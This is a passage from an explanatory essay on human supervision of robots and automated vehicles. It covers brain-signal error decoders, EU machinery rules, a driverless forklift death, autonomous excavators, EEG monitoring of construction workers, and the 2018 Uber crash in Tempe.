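| Enabling function | Causes a protective stop when the person no longer holds the switch correctly | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm per second | PL d |

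The button's default requirement is therefore less demanding than the automatic stop's, which makes sense if the button is only a backup. Very weak robots, which the standard puts in a separate class, usually need only PL b.

The best ErrP decoder in the earlier comparison had a sensitivity of 95.9%, so it missed 4.1% of errors. If a dangerous error occurred once in 2,000 working hours, the decoder would miss one about every 49,000 hours. That is about 20 per million hours, or 20 times the limit for PL d. If dangerous errors occurred every hour, the rate would be 41,000 times the limit. The comparison is rough because performance levels mainly concern faults in equipment, and a decoder can miss an error when nothing is broken.

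Researchers would have to prove a decoder's average performance as well as improve it. To show with 95% confidence that a decoder misses fewer than 1 error in 1,000, they would need it to catch about 3,000 errors in a row. At Baxter's error rate of 30%, this would take about 10,000 trials. If each supervisor needs an individually trained decoder, researchers might have to repeat the test for each supervisor.

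Engineers often make equipment more reliable by duplicating it. Two switches on a gate are safer than one, because the second can stop the robot if the first sticks. Adding a second decoder that reads the same supervisor's brain improves reliability less, because both decoders will miss the error if the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

Nobody certifies the person who presses an emergency stop either. PL c covers the equipment from the button onwards, not the chance that the person never presses it. A factory could therefore add a brain-signal decoder as an extra way to request a stop, while the certified safeguards continue to work without it. Its value would depend on the errors it catches and the production it interrupts, but it couldn't replace a scanner or justify a shorter separation distance.

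If a manufacturer did use a decoder as a safety function, it might also have to follow separate conformity assessment procedures under the Machinery Regulation. These apply to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. They would presumably cover a decoder that keeps learning during use, as Baxter's did between blocks. It is less clear whether they would cover one whose settings no longer change.

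### A driverless forklift that resumed by itself

Mobile robots are harder to watch because they are spread over a whole building. The supervisor mainly has to see which machine has stopped and why. A blocked vehicle can usually wait for minutes, so an alarm or a message on a screen is fast enough. If a person is in the vehicle's path, its own sensors have to stop it because a supervisor would react too slowly.

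In December 2015 a 45-year-old dock coordinator died at a water-bottling plant in Washington State that used laser-guided driverless forklifts. The forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018), the investigators' account, is based on preliminary data.

Strips of plastic wrapping often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and triggered the alarm. The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which kept the vehicle still until someone reset it. If they didn't press the stop, the vehicle resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

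The investigators believe that the man reached under the raised forks for a strip of plastic without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably outside the area the sensor covered. When he removed the plastic, the sensor no longer detected an obstacle and the forks came down on him. A coworker who had heard noises over the radio found him slumped over the vehicle. When the vehicle started moving again, the coworker ran to it and pressed the emergency stop.

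An ErrP decoder would have had little to detect before the forks moved, because the vehicle had stopped correctly and the man was solving the problem. Removing the plastic caused the machine to restart, although he almost certainly didn't mean it as a command. Requiring a deliberate button press before every restart would have taken a little effort each time and might have saved his life.

An earlier death also began with an unintended signal. In 1999, according to NIOSH, a carousel operator's foot tripped a light sensor that set off a robotic platform. Controls that take little effort to use work best for stopping a machine. When a control can also start one, requiring more effort helps protect people from starting it by accident.

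### The EU's rules for supervisors

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can carry out all their essential safety functions in their work area without constant interaction with an operator. It generally doesn't cover road vehicles, so driverless cars fall under other rules.

For these machines, the Regulation introduces a "supervisory function", defined as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. Where relevant, a machine must have this function, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

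The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The device must block these orders unless the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through something like a camera. The supervisor's screen must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and show alerts for dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention.

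These rules shift much of the noticing from the person to the machine. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. It must work in an enclosed zone with protection around the edge, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Preventing a forklift from hitting a pedestrian should therefore not depend solely on how quickly a supervisor reacts.

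The general requirements for machinery support the same conclusion. Designers must take into account the principle of avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is close to Bainbridge's complaint about control rooms. They must also ensure that reasonably foreseeable human errors don't lead to hazardous situations. Managers have complained for two years about people walking into a cell without hanging a padlock, so that error is surely foreseeable.

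Effortless feedback has a limited role in this scheme. Controls must require a deliberate action if their effect involves a hazard, and a machine must normally restart only after a person deliberately operates a control. An ErrP isn't deliberate, so it could at most be an additional reason to stop. Resuming work when the decoder detects a reaction to a needless stop, as suggested earlier, would be hard to justify near people. The Regulation does let a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention, but only if this doesn't create a hazardous situation. The forklift in Washington shows why this condition matters.

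The Regulation is more favourable to other kinds of implicit feedback. Where relevant, machines that learn and act with some autonomy should respond appropriately to people's words, gestures, facial expressions or body movements. They should also show operators what they are about to do, as Baxter did with its first sideways movement, and explain why.

A walking humanoid needs power to keep its balance, so it may fall on someone if an emergency stop cuts that power. Under the Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid might need to crouch or hold on to something before it switches off, and its separation distance has to allow for the time this takes.

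### Robots that ask for help

A person can't watch a hundred robots at once, but the robots can signal when they need attention. By 2022, Amazon, Waymo and several other companies had people remotely helping robots that were stuck or at risk.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide a few supervisors among many robots that all use the same control program. Whenever a person takes over a robot, the system records the situation and the person's action, and trains the shared program to imitate that action. One takeover can therefore improve every robot in the fleet, but a mistaken one also affects them all, although the other examples will dilute its effect.

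At each step, the system gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. The team's new method, C.U.R., first helps robots that can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, then robots that are unsure what to do, and then robots that are likely to fail soon. For an initial period, however, it leaves fallen robots where they are while supervisors demonstrate the task, because a robot that can hardly walk would soon fall again.

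Hoque and colleagues measured the benefit as return on human effort (ROHE):

$$\text{ROHE} = \frac{\text{supervisors}}{\text{robots}} \times \frac{\text{completed tasks}}{1 + \text{supervisor time}}$$

The researchers counted supervisor time in hundreds of steps. If 10 supervisors helped 100 robots for a total of 50,000 steps, and the robots completed 2,000 tasks, the ROHE would be 0.1 × 2,000 / 501, or about 0.4. If the robots completed the same number of tasks with half the help, it would be about 0.8. ROHE has no separate penalty for harm, so a harmless failure and a dangerous one count the same if they prevent the same number of tasks from being completed and require the same amount of help.

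The team simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors for 10,000 steps in three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand manipulating a cube. C.U.R. completed the most tasks in all three, and its ROHE was up to 8.8 times that of the other methods. But in the cube task, its robots needed more resets and its advantage was smaller. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard for the robots, so getting them back to work quickly gave them more chances to drop the cube.

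In simulation, fully trained programs stood in for human supervisors. A second experiment used four real robot arms and two people. Each arm had to push a small cube to a target without hitting the edge of its workspace. When an arm needed help, a remote supervisor looked at an overhead picture and used a keyboard to choose one of four pushes. C.U.R. again did best, but only by a small margin.

One reason was that people are less consistent than programs. If two pushes were equally good, a supervisor might choose either. The robots learned from both choices and became unsure in situations where either push would have been fine, so their uncertainty was a poorer guide to which robot needed help.

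An easier way to signal would have made little difference in the block-pushing experiment. Pressing one of four keys is already easy, and, as in the drilling experiment, the robot couldn't have determined from an ErrP alone which of the other options to choose.

Understanding the situation quickly is presumably the hard part. Hoque and colleagues assume in their model that supervisors know exactly what is going on and can switch between robots without delay. In the simulations, a takeover could be as short as five steps. A cube on a table is much simpler than the plants where Bainbridge's operators needed time to get a feel for the process. Supervising warehouse robots is probably somewhere in between, so the gains in the simulations may shrink when people need time to work out why a robot has asked for help.

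The Machinery Regulation also complicates takeovers of mobile robots, because a supervisor can use the supervisory function to move a machine to safety but not to finish its task. On a plain reading, someone who steers a robot through the rest of its job is operating it by remote control, which has separate requirements. For example, a remotely controlled machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control or if it receives no validation signal within a set time. This requirement works much like an enabling switch over a network.

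Safety requirements also limit what robots may learn from takeovers. The control system must prevent any change to its settings or rules, including during learning, that could lead to a hazardous situation. It must also keep a self-learning machine within its defined task and movement space. For example, a fleet may learn a better way to pick up a box, but it must not learn from an impatient operator to pass unsafely close to people.

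A robot that requests help only when its confidence is low won't report the errors it makes with high confidence. A supervisor might recognize such an error immediately, but with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, most robots are unwatched at any given moment. A brain-signal decoder can't detect a reaction to a robot that nobody is looking at, so a fleet also needs independent checks, such as a scale that weighs each finished box or a camera that compares its contents with the order.

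## Supervising machines on construction sites

Fences and light curtains suit a factory because its layout seldom changes. An excavator changes the site with every bucketful, so a truck route that was safe in the morning may end in a trench by the afternoon. People on foot work close to machines that can weigh 20 tonnes or more. Engine noise drowns out shouts, and many workers wear gloves and need both hands for a tool or for balance. In the American Society of Mechanical Engineers article *Construction Robots that Read Your Mind*, Houtan Jebelli of Penn State gives the example of a worker in a harness 30 feet up who can't type even a few commands for a robotic helper.

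That worker has a better reason to want an effortless channel than anyone in the factory cases. The supervisor of a large machine, by contrast, may sit in an office with both hands free but see the site only through cameras.

### An excavator with an empty cab

In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, a company in San Francisco, announced that its excavators were digging on US construction sites with nobody in the cab. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, lists projects in Texas and Nevada, including a water treatment plant. The machines mostly do early earthwork, such as clearing ground and making rough cuts for foundations.

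A site manager sets the plan, and the machine's software decides how to dig. According to Sacra, a firm that profiles private companies, contractors upload grading plans to a web portal and draw a boundary around the work area. The excavator sends video and data over a 5G or satellite connection, and remote supervisors can intervene. Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, told Oitzman that the system checks its own progress and will "call home if it gets stuck", so supervisors probably don't watch every scoop.

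Construction Dive, a trade publication, reports that the excavator stops automatically if it senses a person or object too close, and pauses if it detects a fault. Neither Construction Dive nor Oitzman describes a stop button on the outside of the machine or a stop command for the remote supervisor. Bedrock may well provide both, but readers cannot tell from the two accounts how quickly a person could stop the machine.

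The automatic stop has to be the main protection for people on foot. Suppose the bucket is 10 metres from the machine's centre and the machine turns at 5 revolutions per minute (invented figures). The bucket then moves at 5.2 metres per second and covers 4.2 metres while the MIT decoder collects its 0.8 seconds of EEG. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach a remote supervisor and the stop command takes another 0.2 seconds to return, the distance grows to 6.3 metres.

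A person's judgement matters more for errors the machine doesn't detect. If an engineer moved a pipe after the manager had uploaded the plan, the excavator could dig in the wrong place without getting stuck or sensing anyone nearby. A labourer beside the trench might notice well before the remote supervisor. The labourer could signal by hand to an operator in the cab, as crews already do to direct heavy machines, but if the cab is empty, the signal works only if the software recognizes it or the remote supervisor is looking. Giving the supervisor an EEG cap wouldn't help, because the labourer is the one who has noticed the error.

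Bedrock first tested its excavators under human supervision for a year. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* describes one project where they loaded earth and rock into trucks with human drivers. In Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*, Dan Green, a project manager at the contractor Sundt, says his best operators aren't interested in the monotony of mass excavation. Watching a machine do it is presumably even duller, so Bainbridge's worry about long, uneventful watches seems relevant here. Green also told ENR that Bedrock's excavators made up about 10% of the utilization on his site, so people nearby still had to look out for many conventional machines.

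### Watching through cameras

A remote supervisor has to understand the site before judging whether the machine is making a mistake, and the display affects how hard that is. *Cognitive Workload in Human-Robot Collaboration in Construction*, a 2026 review by Antwi, Xu and colleagues, compares 32 experiments on the mental effort of working with construction robots. Operators found interfaces with several views less demanding than those with one. Flying cameras were also less demanding than cameras on the ground, especially when their viewpoint followed the operator's task.

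Delay makes remote control more demanding. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people steering a mobile robot with delays of up to half a second. EEG signs of mental effort rose as the delay grew. People seemed to become sensitive to the delay at 100 to 200 milliseconds, and their brain responses levelled off at around 400 milliseconds. Delay matters more to someone who takes over an excavator's digging than to someone who only sends it a new plan.

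These changes help the supervisor notice and judge errors, whereas an easier way to say "stop" helps only once the supervisor has done both. One experiment in the review does support the 2017 argument, because people had a higher workload when responding to a communication than when taking in the information. But other researchers found that autonomous robots imposed more workload than semi-autonomous ones, so giving fewer commands doesn't necessarily make a supervisor's job easier.

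### Commanding a robot by imagination

In 2017, MIT News claimed that interfaces that require users to learn to produce specific thoughts are mentally demanding for people supervising navigation or construction, but it cited no measurements. In 2021, a team at Penn State built an interface of this kind for construction.

In *Brain-computer interface for hands-free teleoperation of construction robots*, Liu, Habibnezhad and Jebelli (2021) had people command a robot by imagining movements. Participants looked at pictures of actions, such as a worker picking up a brick with the right hand, then imagined doing the same. Imagining a hand movement weakens a brain rhythm on the opposite side of the head, so the EEG differs between the left and right hands. Penn State (2021) says the system could send "left", "right" and "stop" commands.

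To tell the movements apart, the team used a method called common spatial patterns. It combines the electrodes into one signal and looks for the weights that make this signal strong during one imagined movement and weak during another. With two movements, it maximises

$$\frac{w^{T} C_{\text{right}}\, w}{w^{T} C_{\text{left}}\, w}$$

where $w$ contains the weight of each electrode, and each $C$ describes how the electrodes' signals vary together during that movement. If the combined signal has a power of 6 during right-hand imagery and 2 during left-hand imagery, the ratio is 3. A ratio near 1 would be useless. A cloud server turned the EEG into commands and sent them to the robot, which adds another connection that can fail between a person's "stop" and the machine.

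The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 90%, but the highlights Liu and colleagues published with it give "almost 80%" with a confidence level above 90%. ASME reports 82% accuracy with 14 participants, but these figures match the team's other 2021 experiment, so ASME may have confused the two. If a delivery took ten commands, all ten would be decoded correctly 35% of the time at 90% accuracy per command, but only 11% of the time at 80%.

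These figures don't show how taxing the interface was, but results from a newer system suggest that the effort can be tolerable. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested the system with 18 healthy people, who looked at an object to select it, then imagined movements to control what the robot did with it. They reported a moderate mental load and low time pressure, and rated usability at 76.94 out of 100. But they were doing everyday tasks with a robot arm, and didn't also have to watch for site hazards such as reversing trucks.

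The 2017 claim is plausible, since concentrating on an imaginary brick leaves less attention for real hazards. To test it, researchers could ask people to watch a site for hazards with and without commanding a robot by imagination, and count the hazards they miss. People using an ErrP decoder should miss fewer, because they only have to watch the robot. A worker in a harness might still prefer imagined commands, because workers can't use an ErrP to request a delivery.

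### A robot that adjusts to mental load

In the Penn State team's other experiment, Liu, Habibnezhad and Jebelli (2021) estimated people's mental load from EEG and changed the robot's speed accordingly, without asking them to send commands (*Brainwave-driven human-robot collaboration in construction*). Fourteen people did a shared construction task with a ground robot at several levels of mental load, and the robot regulated its pace with 81.91% accuracy.

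In *These robots want to read your mind while you work*, Wells describes a study in which participants wore hard hats lined with EEG electrodes. The researchers first recorded a few minutes of baseline to account for any stress participants already had before working with the robot. A program then determined whether each person's mental load was rising, falling or steady, and the robot, which helped to lay bricks, slowed down, sped up or kept its pace accordingly.

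Adjusting a robot's speed to its supervisor's mental load is a more promising use of implicit feedback than a faster "stop", because slowing the robot gives an overloaded person more time to notice and judge an error. But a low load can also mean boredom, and if the robot speeds up when the supervisor's mind has wandered, that person has less time to catch the next mistake. If the system made one decision per minute for an eight-hour shift at 82% accuracy, it would get about 86 of its 480 decisions wrong.

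Penn State called the work a proof of concept on one robot, and its account mentions no trial on a working building site. In follow-up work, *Human-Robot Co-Adaptation in Construction*, Liu and Jebelli (2021) were concerned that robots would strike people working nearby. In *Human Responses to Failure and Task Pace in Construction Human-Robot Collaboration*, which studied supervision more directly, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) had eleven people supervise a robot arm that drew lines at different speeds and sometimes failed. They measured people's thinking, emotions and behaviour, but in a controlled laboratory.

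### EEG under a hard hat

EEG signals reach the scalp at a few millionths to tens of millionths of a volt, and physical work produces much larger ones. A filter can remove a disturbance only if it has different frequencies from the signal the decoder needs:

| Disturbance | Effect on the recording | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Electrodes and cables shift about twice a second, with further disturbance at multiples of that rate | Overlaps with the ErrP and with slow rhythms used to estimate mental load |
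| Clenching the jaw or turning the head | Muscles add strong activity, mostly above 20 cycles per second | Overlaps with faster rhythms used to estimate mental load |
| Sweat | The voltage drifts slowly, and sweat can connect neighbouring electrodes electrically | A filter removes most of the drift but can't separate connected electrodes |
| A hard hat | It presses on electrodes and shifts them when the wearer bends or looks up | Contact can change suddenly at any electrode |

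Mental load changes slowly, so a decoder can average over a minute of EEG and discard the seconds when someone climbed a step. An ErrP lasts less than a second, and a disturbance at that moment can hide it. On a building site, ErrPs are therefore likely to be harder to detect reliably than mental load, even though the 2017 argument depends on them.

Some participants in the 2026 gaze experiment found it uncomfortable to wear an EEG cap and an augmented-reality headset together. Construction workers may also have to wear a hard hat and ear defenders in summer heat. Lining the hard hat with electrodes removes the need for a separate cap, but the hat must still fit properly to protect its wearer.

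Other sensors avoid some of these problems. In the studies that Antwi and colleagues reviewed, six teams used EEG, five tracked eyes, four measured how well the skin conducts electricity and four measured the pulse with light. But pupils also shrink in sunlight, skin conducts better when people sweat, and carrying bricks raises the heart rate. A system that ignores these effects could mistake a worker's response to heat for a response to a difficult decision.

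The review favours gestures for deliberate commands. Three studies found that speech imposed a significantly higher mental load, and adding a controller to speech didn't noticeably reduce it. One experiment with remotely controlled robots found no significant change in workload under different sound conditions, but workload is a poor guide to whether a microphone can pick out "stop" beside a running excavator. Antwi and colleagues also note that most of the 32 studies lacked realistic surroundings, so the advantage of gestures still needs to be confirmed with people who are wearing gloves and carrying things.

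### Reading reactions as surveillance

A hard hat that estimates mental load could show a manager which workers tire early or lose concentration after lunch. Wells asked whether workers would want to give robots, let alone their bosses, access to their thoughts. Jebelli replied that there are safeguards, including anonymous data. But the robot has to slow down for a particular worker based on that worker's own baseline, and in a crew of three it wouldn't be hard to work out whose record is whose. EHS Today's *Using EEG to Provide Insights in Construction Safety* calls for rules on privacy, data ownership and misuse.

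Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for "medical or safety reasons". The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour. Brain signals can qualify, so the main uncertainty is whether a system that reads them infers an emotion.

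An imagined command reveals an intention. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but its workplace ban mentions only emotions, so a command decoder probably falls outside the ban. An ErrP decoder probably does too, because it detects that a person thinks the robot has made a mistake. The ErrP case is less certain, since the Act's preamble lists surprise as an emotion and surprise can contribute to the brain's response. A system that logged how startled each worker was would be much closer to what the ban covers.

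Mental load is harder to classify. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of detecting tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Load is closer to fatigue than to anger. But Penn State also says it aims to monitor workers' "mental and physical stress", and the Commission says that safety reasons don't justify general monitoring of stress at work. An employer may therefore change its legal position by labelling the same reading "stress" instead of "load".

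Even if the reading counts as an emotion, the safety exception might apply. The Commission interprets it narrowly, as protecting life and health but not property. The exception could reasonably cover slowing a robot beside an overloaded bricklayer. The case for speeding the robot up when the bricklayer seems to have spare capacity is much weaker, because the benefit is higher output.

The case for monitoring is that the work is dangerous. Antwi and colleagues count 1,075 deaths among US construction workers in 2023, nearly one in five of all workplace deaths. Bedrock says construction employs 7.5% of the workforce and accounts for 20% of workplace deaths, which would make a construction worker about three times as likely to die at work as someone in another industry. Many workers might accept a sensor if it prevented even a few of those deaths.

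But neither figure counts the people who died because they were mentally overloaded near a machine, or how many of those deaths EEG could have prevented. An excavator that detects people on every side protects tired and alert workers alike, without measuring brain activity. EEG monitoring is easier to defend where such sensors can't help, such as when a worker must stay within a robot's reach to guide a heavy panel it is holding. Even then, the robot needs only an instruction to slow down, so the hard hat could process the EEG itself and delete the recording. This would protect workers better than removing their names from the data, though investigators would have less evidence after an accident.

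## Supervising from inside the car: the 2018 Tempe crash and after

A safety driver sits at the wheel of an automated car, watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Few supervisors have better controls. The brake pedal is a few centimetres from the driver's foot, and in the cars Uber was testing in 2018, braking, steering or accelerating immediately switched off the automation. If supervision fails in such a car, it is probably not because signalling a mistake takes too much effort.

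On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental software, and its safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB's investigators had the car's sensor data and video from a camera facing the driver.

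### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71 km/h | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Label changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
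| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Label changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; software recognizes an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
| 1 | | Brakes still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Automation switches off | Turns the wheel |
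| 0.7 after impact | 60 km/h | | Brakes |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a goal typical of that type of object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's past positions. It predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in the left lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" would stay where it was. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds as she walked across the road without predicting that she would reach the car's lane. The software was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber used motorized dummies to train its safety drivers for such crossings.

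At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for such emergencies because the software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist and might have braked hard for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again, and the safety driver was supposed to take over.

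The pause was meant to let the operator intervene, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the system was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard just to reduce the impact.

Uber had made the same kind of trade-off as the designers of an ErrP decoder, accepting more missed emergencies in return for fewer false alarms. That can be defensible if a person reliably catches what the software misses. Uber's engineers had evidence, described below, that this assumption was weak.

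The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had done nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British closed-course test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

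### A pedal within reach

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and its records show that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

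The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. When the car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was in the part of the road where drivers normally look. Streetlights lit her path and nothing blocked the view.

The NTSB put the latest moment for full braking about two seconds before impact, which seems cautious. It roughly matches the 2.1 seconds the car needed to come to a standstill, but a car that brakes evenly covers only half as much ground in that time as one that keeps its speed. If $v$ is the speed and $a$ the braking rate, a car can stop short of an obstacle if full braking begins at least

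$$t = \frac{v}{2a} = \frac{19.7}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 1.1 \text{ seconds}$$

before it would have arrived. On this estimate, which ignores the time the brakes take to build up force, an attentive driver had about 2.8 seconds after the curve.

Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, after both deadlines had passed. A faster channel could have helped only from then on. If she had been wearing an EEG cap and her brain had registered the error the instant she looked up, the MIT decoder would still have needed 0.8 seconds of EEG, leaving 0.2 seconds to brake. Full braking in that time would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 58 km/h.

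The intervention failed because Vasquez noticed the danger too late. Once she noticed it, she reacted in about a second, which isn't slow. Earlier in the trip, the car had alerted her that it was about to hand back control, and she took the wheel three seconds after the alert. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to respond.

### Probable cause and the criminal case

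The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the safety driver, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the automation. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, as contributing factors.

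Uber had known that safety drivers used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them on video, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But it generally checked the recordings only after someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

Uber had also removed the second person from each car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave the logging to the driver, on a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. This is an awkward precedent for easier interfaces, because the tablet made events easier to report and Uber used the saved effort to halve the crew.

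Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). Her lawyers argued that Uber shared responsibility because it hadn't required a second employee and had deactivated the emergency braking (IoT World Today, *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*). A county prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company.

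WSIU (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour. She had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", which is probably how it seemed to her, since she looked up one second before the impact.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Vasquez had completed the 18-kilometre test loop 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. Each uneventful lap made glancing away seem safer. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully than they should, typically because it seldom fails. Research in the agency's report shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

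Test cars now fail much less often. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, reports how far cars drove per disengagement in California in 2025. A disengagement is when a human takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. The last column assumes an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

| Company | Miles per disengagement | Hours of watching per disengagement |
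|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 646 | 26 |
| Waymo | 19,234 | 769 |
| Zoox | 60,682 | 2,427 |

A safety driver in one of Waymo's test cars would therefore work about 19 forty-hour weeks between disengagements, and one at Zoox would work more than a year. Many disengagements are presumably harmless, so emergencies would be rarer still. A Nuro driver has to intervene every few shifts, which Consumer Watchdog presents as alarming. That may be a fair judgment of the software, but intervening that often reminds the driver why the job exists.

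Attention also falls within a single shift. Wartime radar operators on long watches were missing submarines, so the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. In his classic experiment, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, once a second, and report the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Bainbridge's limit of half an hour for effective watching rests on research of this kind.

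Driving seems to be similar. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the watching demanding and stressful, so it is wrong to treat a safety driver's job as easy work that people simply neglect.

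A decline of this sort doesn't explain the Tempe crash very well, though. Vasquez's phone was streaming before the car reached the public road, and the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since she last took over. Complacency built up over many earlier trips is a better explanation. More frequent breaks would help against fatigue and fading attention, but they wouldn't change an operator's learned expectation that nothing will happen.

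### How long it takes to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment a car asks for help to the moment the driver brakes or steers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average was 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People took over faster in urgent situations and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone.

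At its speed, Uber's car travelled 53 metres in 2.7 seconds. Vasquez needed three seconds after the earlier alert, which was close to the average and suggests that a phone in the console hadn't made her unusually slow. She would still have been too slow to act on Volvo's warning, which would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, so the benefit would have come from the automatic brakes.

These times measure only the first response. A driver may grab the wheel within two seconds but steer the wrong way, because noticing a problem takes less time than identifying it. The experiments also measure from the moment the car issues a takeover request. When the software doesn't detect its own error, it issues no request, and the time the driver takes to notice the problem is added to the response time.

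### Brain signals at the wheel

Rus included driverless cars among the machines that brain signals could help people supervise, and researchers have recorded ErrPs in a moving car. *EEG-based decoding of error-related brain activity in a real-world driving task* (Zhang, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which twenty-two people drove in a simulator and eight drove a real car. Before each junction, a display showed a direction, as if a driving assistant were guessing where the driver meant to turn. If the guess was wrong, a decoder was supposed to detect the driver's ErrP.

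Its accuracy in offline analysis was about 70% in the simulator and 68% in the real car, and it performed about as well in live tests. The small drop in the real car is encouraging. Walking and heavy work badly disturb EEG, but a driver sits fairly still and has a headrest.

The decoder's accuracy is too low for correcting a good assistant, however. As with the sorting robot, an assistant that obeyed the decoder would do worse if its own guesses were right more than about 68% of the time. The decoder would be better used to teach an assistant a driver's habits over many trips.

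In the experiment, the displayed direction also appeared at a known moment, when the driver was looking for it. In Tempe, Uber's car carried on at a steady speed when it should have slowed down, and nothing on a screen marked the start of that error. A decoder would have had to search continuously for a reaction to the car's failure to slow down.

Detecting the intention to brake avoids this problem, because the person is reacting to the hazard itself. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving* (2011), Haufe, Treder and colleagues had 18 people follow a car that sometimes braked hard. The 130-millisecond gain mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, and at the speed of the Tempe car it would shorten the stopping distance by about 2.6 metres.

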